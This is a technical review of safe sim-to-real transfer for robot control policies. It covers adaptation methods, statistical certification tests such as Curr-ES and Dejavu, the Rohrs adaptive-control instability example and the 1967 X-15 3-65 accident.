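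Effects that SCOUT's training did not vary can still cause errors in its adaptation. If the box also stuck to the table, the program would choose whichever q gave the smallest error, and that q might represent a wrong centre of mass. SCOUT also adapted less well to centres of mass that were skipped in training. In simulation, it needed 4.6 attempts to pick up the bar for these, compared with 2.3 for those covered in training. A policy without adaptation, trained on the full range, needed 5.0.

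SCOUT has no safety constraint and learns from failed attempts, which is acceptable for a cardboard box but would not be for a glass container.

### Retraining the policy or choosing another

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep training the policy's weights on the real robot. To stop the policy from losing its general skills, they add a penalty to the training objective:

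(λ/2) × sum over weights of F × (weight − its value after simulation)²

F is large for weights that strongly affected the policy's actions in simulation, so those weights change least. The method also tracks safety cost separately from reward. It updates the policy only to reduce cost when the cost is above its limit, and only to increase reward when the cost is well below it. Near the limit, it combines the two updates and removes the parts that conflict.

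In the main test, a KUKA arm used two joints to reach four targets in turn. A run ended and incurred a cost if either joint reached a preset angle. The policy trained in simulation hit this joint limit for some targets. Further training on reward alone made the arm move faster, overshoot and hit the joint limit more often. When the further training included cost, the average cost fell to a limit ten times stricter than the one used in simulation, partly because the arm slowed down near the targets or stayed away from a target close to the joint limit.

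In a second task, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box without hitting its stand. Grasp success on the real robot rose from 20% to 60%, and the measured collision cost fell to zero. These results cover five random seeds. If each seed contributed one grasp, successes rose from one to three out of five, and two equally good policies would produce a difference at least that large in favour of the new method about one time in four.

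Retraining does not require a physical model, so it has no model parameters that a missing force could distort. But it is slow; the four reaching targets took 400 runs of up to ten seconds each. It also reduces unsafe actions mainly after the robot has experienced their consequences, though automatic stops limited the harm from such mistakes in these tests. Josifovski and colleagues assume that changes on the real robot stay within the ranges randomised in simulation, and say that their method cannot yet detect when this assumption is false.

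An earlier approach leaves the policies unchanged and learns only which one to use. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) stores many simulation-trained policies, such as different ways for an arm to hit a hockey puck across a surface with unknown friction. It records each policy's worst safety score over a range of simulated conditions. On the robot, two Gaussian processes learn how real rewards and safety scores differ from the simulated ones.

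Before each trial, the program rejects every policy whose predicted safety score, minus a multiple of its uncertainty, is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.80 and the multiple is 2. A policy with a predicted score of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.02 passes, because 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. One with a score of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.10 fails, because 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Kaushik and colleagues report that the robot found good policies within a few minutes, with fewer safety violations than the other methods they compared.

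Because the program learns scores instead of physics, it can account for a missing force without identifying it. But it gets only one safety score from each trial, and a missing force might make every stored policy unsafe.

### Adapt the model, learn a correction or fall back

These methods differ most sharply in what happens when the policy proposes something dangerous:

| Method | What changes on the robot | What can block an unsafe action |
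|---|---|---|
| Drone with a suspended load | Named parameters | A backup plan from the same physical model |
| Fisac and colleagues | A correction to the physical model | A safety controller, at the edge of the safe set or when the check fails |
| SOOPER | The whole motion model and the policy | A backup policy trained beforehand |
| SafeDPA | A latent code, after fine-tuning | A filter based on the learned model |
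| SafeAPT | The choice of policy | A test before each trial, but nothing during it |
| Safe Continual Domain Adaptation | The policy's weights | Nothing until the robot reaches a limit and stops |
| SCOUT | A latent code | Nothing |

Adapting a physical model makes the best use of scarce data, because the model's equation can predict motions that the robot has never made. Engineers can also check a named parameter against a separate measurement. This method is the best choice when the equation includes every force that matters, but the robot's data may not show whether it does.

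A learned correction is most useful when engineers know most, but not all, of the physics. Fisac and colleagues kept the effects of gravity and thrust in their model, so the Gaussian process had to learn only the remaining effects. SOOPER uses no physical equation, so it can represent more effects, but its predictions have less basis where it has no data. Either approach suits a robot that repeats similar movements, because the data then cover the conditions in which it works.

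Falling back is useful because it can work before the robot has learned anything. The coasting cart hits the wall after 2.3 seconds, while Fisac and colleagues' drone needed ten seconds of flight and two of computation to learn its first correction. A robot that meets a new force close to an obstacle may not have that long. A fallback needs only a warning and a response that remains safe under the new force. When the fan came on, the drone's fallback worked even though the program never learned a model of the wind.

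Researchers can combine these approaches, as Fisac and colleagues did. The harder disagreement is over how much the fallback may depend on the model in doubt. A backup plan computed from that model is easy to produce and follows the robot's latest estimates, but it ignores any dynamics the model omits. A policy trained beforehand with a wide margin is unaffected by errors the robot makes while learning, but its safety still depends on how accurately someone estimated the simulator's error.

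## Statistical tests before deployment

Engineers can use a statistical test, rather than their own judgement, to decide whether a policy is ready. The test uses a sample of runs and has a stated chance of error. The sample can come from the simulator or the real system, and one recent method samples the real system without running the untested policy.

### Sampling the simulator

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train and test a neural-network policy in one loop, which they call Curr-ES. Their unit of testing is a scenario, meaning a starting state plus a sequence of disturbances. The program trains the policy on a small set of scenarios, then draws new ones at random and simulates each for a fixed number of steps. If the policy breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward in any of them,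 the program adds that scenario to the training set, retrains, and starts the test again from scratch. A policy that passes gets this certificate:

with confidence at least 1 − δ, P(a new scenario breaks a limit or earns too little reward) ≤ ε

Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1%. As with clean hardware runs, this requires 459 consecutive scenarios without a failure, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. The safety requirement is a chance constraint on whole runs.

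The certificate does not show that a policy never fails. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which introduced the loop, claims that its policy for a simulated humanoid never falls, whatever the starting state. But a policy that falls in one scenario out of 200 satisfies a 1% limit and would get through 459 scenarios without a fall about 10% of the time. The confidence level also applies only to a single test. If the loop tested ten policies that each failed in slightly more than 1% of scenarios, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 10%.

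Curr-ES also tries to enlarge the region from which it draws starting states. It begins with an ellipsoid in which a simple linear controller is provably safe if the robot follows a linear approximation of its dynamics. It then lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid, adapts the policy to the larger region and tests the new policy. If the policy passes, Curr-ES moves on to the next axis. Otherwise it goes back to the last policy that passed and stops lengthening that axis. The search ends when no axis can grow.

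For a cart balancing a pole, the final region was 6.14 times as large as the one from control theory, and for a quadrotor it was 224.04 times as large. The average growth per axis was almost the same in both cases, about 57%. The ratios differ because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve, and lengthening every axis by 57% multiplies the volume by about 6 in four dimensions and 224 in twelve.

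The two kinds of region also have different guarantees. The control-theory guarantee covers every state in the ellipsoid for unlimited time, but only for the linear model. The statistical certificate covers a more realistic simulator for a limited time, and allows failure from up to 1% of the region. The quadrotor's original ellipsoid fills 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a policy could fail from every state in the original ellipsoid and still meet the 1% limit. This is unlikely in practice because the original ellipsoid surrounds the hovering state, which the drone must reach at the end of every run.

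Curcio and colleagues ran the same test on four ordinary reinforcement learning policies trained with domain randomisation, and none passed. In the enlarged regions, the policies broke a safety limit in 7% to 20% of the cart's scenarios and 15% to 54% of the quadrotor's. Their average returns had levelled off at similar values during training, so the training curves did not show how often they failed.

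### What a clean simulated sample leaves out

All the scenarios share one set of equations. The noisier version of Curr-ES adds random errors of 5% to the sensor readings and 1% of the maximum action to the motor commands. On the cart, the maximum is 10 N, so the added force has a standard deviation of 0.1 N and changes 50 times a second. Averaged over a second, its standard deviation is about 0.014 N. A steady drag of 0.1 N missing from the simulator would be seven times as large, so this kind of random noise would almost never reproduce its effect.

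More scenarios would not help. In the earlier example of the cart that coasts into a wall, a million simulated runs without a crash would tighten the certificate, but the real cart would still crash.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an audit of neural-network simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulators were built from 10,000 rows of recorded data that contained no falls. Policies trained in them fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes. One fall in 512 would ordinarily give 95% confidence that the fall rate is below 1%. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes that used physics instead of the learned networks. Training had steered the policies towards situations where the simulators were wrong in their favour, and running more episodes in those simulators could not reveal the error.

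Hardware trials can reveal it, if only for the conditions of the trial. Curcio and colleagues ran three controllers on a real cart and pole: the linear controller, Curr-ES, and Curr-ES trained with noise. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and started with the cart 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 m from its target. They repeated the runs with a powerful fan blowing, a force that no simulated scenario had included. The table gives the number of steps each controller took to settle:

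| Controller | Without the fan | With the fan |
|---|---|---|
| Linear controller | 953 to 1,000 | 118 to 969 |
| Curr-ES | 699 to 941 | 910 to 1,000 |
| Curr-ES trained with noise | 58 to 85 | 62 to 86 |

Both neural policies passed their simulated tests without a violation, but on the hardware one settled about ten times as fast as the other. The certificate did not indicate this difference.

On a real quadrotor flying between waypoints in a cage, the linear controller failed when the fan was on. Both neural policies completed the course, and the one trained with noise followed it more accurately. The linear controller was the only one of the three with a mathematical proof of safety, but the proof held only for its model, just as a statistical certificate from a simulator holds only for that simulator.

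These trials are good evidence that the noise-trained policy tolerates a moderate wind. They provide little evidence about its failure rate, because Curcio and colleagues measured settling times and tracking errors on the hardware and did not count safety violations. Even six clean runs, one for each condition on the cart, would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 39%.

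Curcio and colleagues also propose measuring readiness by the size of the verified region. They compared the final policies with earlier ones that had passed the test only on the original small region. The early cart policy that was trained without noise could not stabilise the system, and neither early quadrotor policy finished its course in the Gazebo simulator. But the comparison doesn't separate the size of the region from two other explanations: the final policies had trained for longer, and the course may have taken the early ones outside their small regions.

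### A laboratory between the simulator and the world

The earlier *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) added a stage called Lab between simulation and deployment, which the paper compared to a test track for autonomous cars. It trained a distribution of policies in varied simulations, then fine-tuned that distribution in Lab environments closer to the intended use. A backup policy took over whenever the main one seemed about to make a collision inevitable.

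Their guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which bounds how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on the cases it learned from. For scores between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound is

average score in new environments ≥ average score in N Lab environments − √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

KL measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution of policies. With N = 1,000, KL = 5 and δ = 0.01, the deduction is 0.083, so a robot that stayed safe in 95% of the Lab environments would stay safe in at least 86.7% of new ones, with 99% confidence.

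The bound assumes that the Lab and real environments come from the same distribution. Hsu and colleagues used it for a quadruped that navigates indoors by camera. Realistic room layouts were one of the Lab settings, and they tested the robot in real rooms. Testing in a thousand layouts can show how a robot copes with unfamiliar furniture. But if its feet slip on real floors but not in any of the Lab environments, the real rooms fall outside the distribution and the bound doesn't apply to them.

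### Judging a new policy by the old one's runs

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) take their sample from the real system. Their method, Dejavu, applies when a safe policy, the incumbent, is already running there and an engineer has trained a candidate in simulation to replace it. The candidate can come from any training method, including SPiDR from As and colleagues. Dejavu uses only the incumbent's runs to estimate the candidate's cost on the real system.

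This is possible because both policies choose actions at random, with known probabilities. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the system's probabilities for what happens next. The system's part is the same for both policies, so it cancels when one divides the candidate's probability of a run by the incumbent's. What remains is the importance weight:

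weight up to step t = product over all steps up to t of (candidate's probability of the action / incumbent's probability of it)

Dejavu multiplies each cost by the weight up to that step, adds up the results with the usual discounting, and averages over runs.

Suppose a robot chooses twice between driving fast and driving slowly. The incumbent policy drives fast with probability 0.4 each time, and the candidate policy with probability 0.6. On the real floor, the robot skids and incurs a cost of 1 if it drives fast both times. The simulator leaves out skidding, so the candidate's simulated cost is zero.

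Each fast choice has a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each slow one 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The incumbent will drive fast twice in about 16 of 100 runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the weighted costs add up to 36 and the estimate is 0.36 per run. This matches the candidate's true expected cost of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even though the candidate has never driven the robot and nobody has modelled the skid.

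### Betting on the candidate

An estimate from a limited number of runs may be too low by chance, so Dejavu promotes a candidate only when an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the budget. It computes the bound with a betting game. The program divides each run's weighted cost by its largest possible value to get a number Y between 0 and 1, and puts the budget on the same scale as m. It starts with a capital of 1, and after each run it multiplies the capital by

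1 + λ × (m − Y)

The program sets the stake λ before it looks at the run. If the candidate's true average cost is exactly m, the bet is fair and the capital doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α to at most α. If the true cost is higher than m, the odds are worse still. A capital of 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the cost is below the budget, and at that point the program promotes the candidate. (It first subtracts a small allowance from the budget for costs after the end of the recorded runs.)

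With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, a cost-free run multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a run with the largest possible cost halves it. For α = 0.05 the capital has to reach 20, which takes eight cost-free runs in a row.

The betting test is practical because Ville's inequality bounds its error rate at all sample sizes at once. Dejavu can therefore check after each batch of 32 or 64 runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Doing the same with an ordinary test would raise the true error rate above the stated one, because each check is another chance to pass by luck.

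### Sharing out the chance of error

A system in long use will test many candidates, so if each test had a 5% chance of promoting an unsafe one, an unsafe promotion would eventually become likely. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a lifetime limit α on the chance of an unsafe promotion and release it in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Counting from zero, share k is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), and the shares add up to 1. With the 7.5% limit used in their experiments, the first three shares are 3.75%, 1.25% and 0.625%.

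A new share becomes available each time a candidate replaces the incumbent. Dejavu gives half of the first share, 1.875%, to the first candidate and reserves the other half for later candidates in case the first one fails. When a candidate passes, its allowance carries over to the first test of the next one. A correct promotion doesn't use up the allowance, and after a wrong one the lifetime guarantee has already failed. After one immediate promotion, the next candidate therefore starts with 2.7% instead of less than 1.25%.

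Tangri and Calliess allow another 2.5% for the possibility that the original policy was unsafe. The total chance of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the cost budget is then at most 10%, however many candidates the engineers test. The budget limits average cost, whereas the Curr-ES certificate is a chance constraint.

### Does a poor simulator only cost data?

According to Tangri and Calliess, the quality of the simulator affects how much real data the test needs but not whether its guarantee holds. This is correct for the test itself, which uses no simulated data. A bad simulator produces candidates whose real cost is close to the budget or above it. The closer the cost is to the budget, the more runs the test needs, and a candidate above the budget passes with at most the test's allowed probability of error. With a bad enough simulator, the incumbent policy would stay in place.

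Even good candidates need a lot of data to pass the first test. For a simulated running robot with runs of 1,000 steps, the paper's lower bound implies that a candidate with zero cost needs at least 424 runs on average, and one with a cost of 3 against a budget of 5 needs at least 1,061. On a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, 424 runs would take about 2.4 hours.

The guarantee assumes that costs and importance weights both have known maximums. The maximum cost is easy to set when each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The assumption about weights is more demanding because it requires the candidate to act much like the incumbent. Weights multiply at every step, so even small differences build up. Dejavu therefore penalises candidates in training for departing from the incumbent, and it clips any weight above a limit, which was about 2.72 in the experiments.

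Clipping makes a candidate look safer than it is. Suppose the candidate in the driving example chooses "fast" with probability 0.8. Two fast choices then have a weight of 4, which the program cuts to 2.72. The estimated cost is 0.16 × 2.72 = 0.43, but the true cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With a budget of 0.5 and enough data, the program would promote this unsafe policy with high confidence.

Engineers can detect clipping from the average weight, which is exactly 1 at every step if no clipping occurs. In the altered driving example, it falls to 0.80 at the second step. In Tangri and Calliess's three experiments, the mean retained weights were 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98, so clipping occurred and the theorem's assumption did not strictly hold.

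They also prove a limit on the resulting error, but it is not reassuring for the running robot. If the retained weight were 0.80 at every step, the true cost could exceed the estimate by up to 20, four times the budget of 5. If the lost weight instead grew steadily from zero to 40% over the run, discounting would reduce the possible error to about 4. Both figures assume that all the lost weight belonged to steps with the maximum cost, so the actual error was probably smaller.

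Because the candidate must behave similarly to the incumbent, a policy can improve only so much at once. Suppose both policies add random noise with the same spread to a single motor command, and the candidate shifts the average command by a tenth of that spread. Clipping then removes about 13% of the weight by step 100 and about 82% by step 1,000. A large improvement would therefore require a series of small promotions. Dejavu also could not start from a deterministic incumbent, such as a Curr-ES policy, because it would have no data on any other action.

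The same restriction applies to forces missing from the simulator. The incumbent's data reflect every force on the real system, but if a force matters only in manoeuvres the incumbent almost never makes, the data contain few examples of its effects, and clipping reduces their weight.

The test also assumes that engineers do not use the current incumbent's data, or the result of an earlier test on those data, to train or choose the next candidate. Otherwise they could adjust candidates until one happened to fit the sample. This restriction makes the simulator harder to improve. If the runs show that the simulator lacks damping, engineers must set some runs aside for adding it and test the new candidate on others.

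### Results on simulated "production" systems

Tangri and Calliess have not yet tested Dejavu on hardware. Each of their three "production" systems was a second simulator with different settings. In the first, a running robot had stronger motors than in training, and up to 10% less mass and 20% less damping. In the second, a robot driving past hazards had 10% to 35% less damping, and its motors responded one step late, a delay absent from the training simulator. In the third, a traveller on a frozen lake slipped more often than in training.

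Each Dejavu experiment was repeated with 20 random seeds, and the paper reports that Dejavu stayed within its lifetime limit in all three tasks. The paper also plots the share of seeds whose current policy was over budget but gives no figures. Even if that share was zero throughout, 20 seeds would only show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 14%. Confirming the 10% limit would take 29 seeds, none of them over budget.

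An older method that also tests candidates on the incumbent's data was safe too, but its policies hardly improved. A method that trained directly on the production system earned the most reward but often deployed policies that were over budget. SPiDR, which uses no test, stayed safe but earned less than Dejavu. However, Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty separately for each task, using trial runs on the production system that its reported data use excludes. Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million production steps per seed on the running robot, which would take about 53 hours at 50 steps a second.

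None of these experiments changed the production system while it was running. Dejavu's guarantee assumes that the dynamics stay fixed and that runs are independent, and Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as a problem for future work. A drone's incumbent policy might collect all its data in still air with new batteries. The candidate could then pass the test correctly and still exceed its budget once the batteries aged or the wind rose.

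## Accident evidence: adaptive flight control and the X-15

Aircraft flew with self-adjusting controllers decades before roboticists trained policies in simulation. In 1967, a pilot died in an X-15 that had such a controller. Several failures contributed to the accident, and the controller's role is easier to understand after a simpler example from 1985, which can be explained with a few lines of algebra.

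### A second feedback loop

An ordinary feedback controller measures the motion and acts to correct it. An adaptive controller adds a second loop that uses the measured motion to adjust the controller's gains. The new gains change the controller's actions, which in turn affect the motion it measures next. If the designers left some of the system's dynamics out of their model, the second loop can adjust the gains in the wrong direction, and the resulting motion can then push them further that way.

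In the late 1970s, researchers proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that all these proofs assumed the engineer knew the system's relative degree, which determines how far its output can lag behind a very fast command. They then simulated a system that violates this assumption:

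y = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × u

Here u is the control input, y is the output, and s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The designers' model is the first fraction alone, in which y changes at a rate of −y + 2u. The second fraction is the unmodelled part, which passes slow commands almost unchanged but delays and weakens fast ones, as a sluggish motor would.

The controller responds to a command r with

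u = k_r × r + k_y × y

It compares y with the output y_m of a reference model, 3/(s + 3), which describes the desired response. The error e = y − y_m then changes the gains:

rate of change of k_r = −r × e

rate of change of k_y = −y × e

For the designers' model, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 give exactly the desired response, and no negative value of k_y makes the loop unstable. For the full system, a loop with fixed gains becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17. (Its characteristic polynomial is s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y, and stability requires 229 − 458k_y to lie between 0 and 31 × 259.)

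Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, well inside the stable range. These are five of their runs, with frequencies in radians per second:

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Gains drift, then unstable |
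| 0 | 3.0 | Gains drift, then unstable |

In the first run, the command oscillates at the frequency where the full system lags by 180 degrees, so the output's oscillation reaches its trough when the command peaks. The adaptive law raises k_r, as it would if the output were too weak. This enlarges the oscillation opposing the command, so the error grows and k_r rises faster.

Gains of about k_r = 1.28 and k_y = −5.1 would make the full system match the reference model at 8 rad/s, so the controller has stable gains to settle at, but no pair of gains produces a match at 16.1 rad/s.

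### Gains that drift

The last run needs no special frequency. With r = 0, the reference output is also zero, so the error equals the measured output y, disturbance included. The second adaptation rule becomes

rate of change of k_y = −y²

A square is never negative, so k_y can only fall. While it falls slowly, the measured output stays close to 3/(1 − 2k_y), which is 1.30 at the start and 0.09 when k_y reaches −17. The error the controller is supposed to reduce therefore keeps shrinking until the loop becomes unstable.

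Integrating the rule gives about 800 seconds for k_y to reach the limit. In Rohrs and colleagues' simulation, plotted over roughly 1,100 seconds, the output stayed settled for a long time before the instability appeared, so a ten-minute test would have missed it. They also report that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. Reducing the disturbance from 3 to 0.3 therefore increases the calculated time to about 22 hours.

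A fixed linear controller doesn't have this problem. If its loop is stable, a bounded disturbance causes a bounded error, however long it lasts.

### How general is the example?

A 1983 version of the same paper concluded that the algorithms could not be used in practice because the physical system would eventually become unstable. The 1985 version limits the warning to the algorithms as the literature presented them, and says that sufficiently informative commands may overcome some of the problems.

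In a commentary printed with the later version, Karl Johan Åström attributed the problem to the command. With a constant command, the controller can learn only the system's steady response. In the example, that response is correct whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y, so k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 fit the data as well as k_r = 10.5 and k_y = −10 do. A disturbance can then move the gains along this line until they leave the stable range. Åström recommended a command that varies slowly enough not to excite the unmodelled dynamics and strongly enough to outweigh the noise.

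Rohrs and colleagues also made the run at 16.1 rad/s deliberately hard. They chose the critical frequency, and they made the oscillation large so that the failure would appear within a reasonable simulation time. Drift is harder to dismiss, because with constant commands it occurred at every disturbance frequency they tried. They also replied that informative commands might protect only against extremely small modelling errors. The command at 16.1 rad/s met the usual test for being informative, yet it caused the instability.

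### What the remedies cost

Researchers responded to such failures by modifying the adaptation rule in several ways. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) dates these modifications after the Rohrs example and lists adaptive control as widely used in industry since then. The run with a constant disturbance of 3 shows the effect of each modification.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. With a threshold of 0.5, k_y stops at −2.5, but the controller no longer adapts to errors below 0.5. The engineer also has to know how large the disturbance's effect will be. A threshold of 0.05 would be too low, because k_y would pass −17 before the error became that small.

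Leakage steadily pulls each gain towards zero or another preset value. If the pull on k_y is 0.01 × k_y, the drift stops at about −5.8. However, when the data are uninformative, leakage gradually erases what the controller has learned, which is dangerous for a drone or any other machine that needs feedback to stay upright. The pull must also be strong enough, since in this example a constant disturbance larger than about 14 would still drive k_y past the limit.

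Projection keeps the gains within limits that the engineer sets, say between −10 and 0 for k_y. This rules out any better gains outside the limits, and someone has to know which limits are safe. The designers' model doesn't show this, because every negative k_y is stable in it. Limits that are safe for fixed gains may not be enough, because in the first run the instability began while the gains were well inside that range. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to guarantee robustness to unmodelled dynamics, but only for linear systems with constant dynamics whose whole state the sensors can measure.

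Commands that produce informative data make the machine move when its task may require it to stay still. Åström's alternative is to monitor the data and switch adaptation off while they are uninformative, but the controller can't adapt to changes while adaptation is off.

Rohrs and colleagues also asked for "safety nets", such as a switch to a backup controller already known to be stable, which some current robots have. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues later proposed a safety net of this kind in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. The adaptive law selects a candidate controller, and a separate program decides from that controller's recent record whether to use it.

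### The X-15's adaptive autopilot

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew both in dense air and in air so thin that its control surfaces had almost no effect. In two of the three X-15s, the pilot could select the control gains. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive system that set the gains automatically.

According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the rate the pilot had commanded and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. It raised this gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The system therefore needed no accurate aerodynamic model, but by design it worked close to instability and had to reduce the gain in time to stay stable.

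Reducing the gain works only if the surfaces can follow their commands. The X-15's surfaces moved at no more than 26 degrees per second, so a sweep of 30 degrees took at least 1.15 seconds. If the autopilot commands faster movement, the surface falls behind, and the added lag can sustain the oscillation. During development, NASA's engineers encountered these rate limits, as well as looseness in the controls and structural resonance. Their report on the whole programme also lists flights in which the aircraft's motions diverged because the gain rose above the stable level in combination with mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation.

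X-15s with the standard, non-adaptive stability system also oscillated. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) describes a sustained oscillation, mainly in roll, when the system's gain was high and the air was dense.

### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes, and Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments that supplied his flight data.

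Adams continued with the planned experiments. While he rocked the wings for one of them, the aircraft banked further than planned and began to yaw slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. Half a minute later, the flight controller told him that his heading was good. Adams then took direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air, using a separate stick, but he didn't correct the yaw. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

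*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing triggered the accident and that the loads from the final oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They trace the arcing to management's failure to require environmental tests of experimental equipment. They also fault ground control and the aircraft's design for not alerting Adams that his controls and data might be unreliable. The adaptive system contributed because a fault in it could interfere with the pilot's control and because it had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum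 gain.

Explanations of what Adams perceived are less certain. His main attitude display had two modes, and the evidence suggests that he responded to the less common one as if it were the normal one. The accident board speculated that he was prone to disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments. They judge that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. That safeguard depended on him remembering the step while he was extremely busy.

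### A simulated crash

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, and revisited the study in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). For the 2008 paper they had no recorded data from the accident flight, so they took the order of events from an account that included the radio transcript. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface for pitch and roll.

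The simulated aircraft's heading drifted and paused at about 15 degrees. The aircraft left its flight path near the top of the climb and spun. The adaptive gain then oscillated and prevented a recovery. Dydek and colleagues attribute the crash to a sudden change in the controls that took the aircraft too far from the dynamics assumed in the design, so even variable gains were inadequate. Their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

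The simulation shows that such a loss of control could produce much of the recorded sequence, but it doesn't show that the loss occurred. NASA's account describes disturbed electronics and intermittent control, with arcing that stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Because the simulated pilot was a simple controller that followed the planned altitude and speed, the simulation can't test whether a confusing display or false reassurance from the ground led to the spin.

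Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the same fault. They designed this controller for loss of control effectiveness and for surfaces that reach the end of their travel, so its equations already included the kind of fault they simulated. Their claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers goes well beyond this test.

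### The other flights

The MH-96 also worked well on many flights. NASA reports that it adequately compensated for changes in the aircraft's configuration and gave a nearly constant response across almost all aerodynamic flight conditions. Pilots usually didn't notice when an electronic component failed, because backup channels and gain adjustments compensated. This compensation is useful in flight, but it can hide a developing fault. On the system's first flight, according to a report that Aviations Militaires reproduces, the yaw controls oscillated about ten times a second during the climb, and the crew switched that channel to a fixed gain. NASA has since flown an adaptive neural-network controller on a modified F-15.

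*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The crash establishes that an adaptive controller can destabilise a real aircraft with fatal results, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens. With one loss in 65 flights, the one-sided 95% confidence bounds on the loss rate are 0.08% and 7.1% per flight. The crash also does not show that the adaptive aircraft, the X-15-3, was more dangerous than the other two X-15s. It made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so if the control system had made no difference, the single fatal accident would still have had about a 33% chance of happening on that aircraft.

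### From gains to beliefs

The MH-96 adjusted one gain per axis according to the size of an oscillation. It used no probability distribution and did not estimate mass or damping. A robot that updates a belief about its parameters also has the second feedback loop, but its loop behaves differently in two respects.

An exact Bayesian belief about a fixed parameter usually settles, though possibly on a wrong value, because each new measurement has less influence as data accumulate. The adaptation rule in the Rohrs example never reduces the influence of new data, so a small, persistent disturbance can move the gains indefinitely. The drone controller of Vahs and colleagues falls between the two because smoothing its belief gradually reduces the influence of old measurements.

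A belief also affects the control loop only through the plan the controller computes from it. A wrong cable length may lead to a bad path without making the drone's corrections stronger. A wrong mass is closer to the Rohrs example. Suppose a controller sets each correcting force to the estimated mass times the desired acceleration, and a force missing from its model leads it to estimate twice the true mass. Every correction is then twice as strong as intended. If an unmodelled motor delay makes the loop unstable at 1.5 times the intended strength, the robot will start to oscillate, and the next update to the mass estimate will use data from that oscillation.
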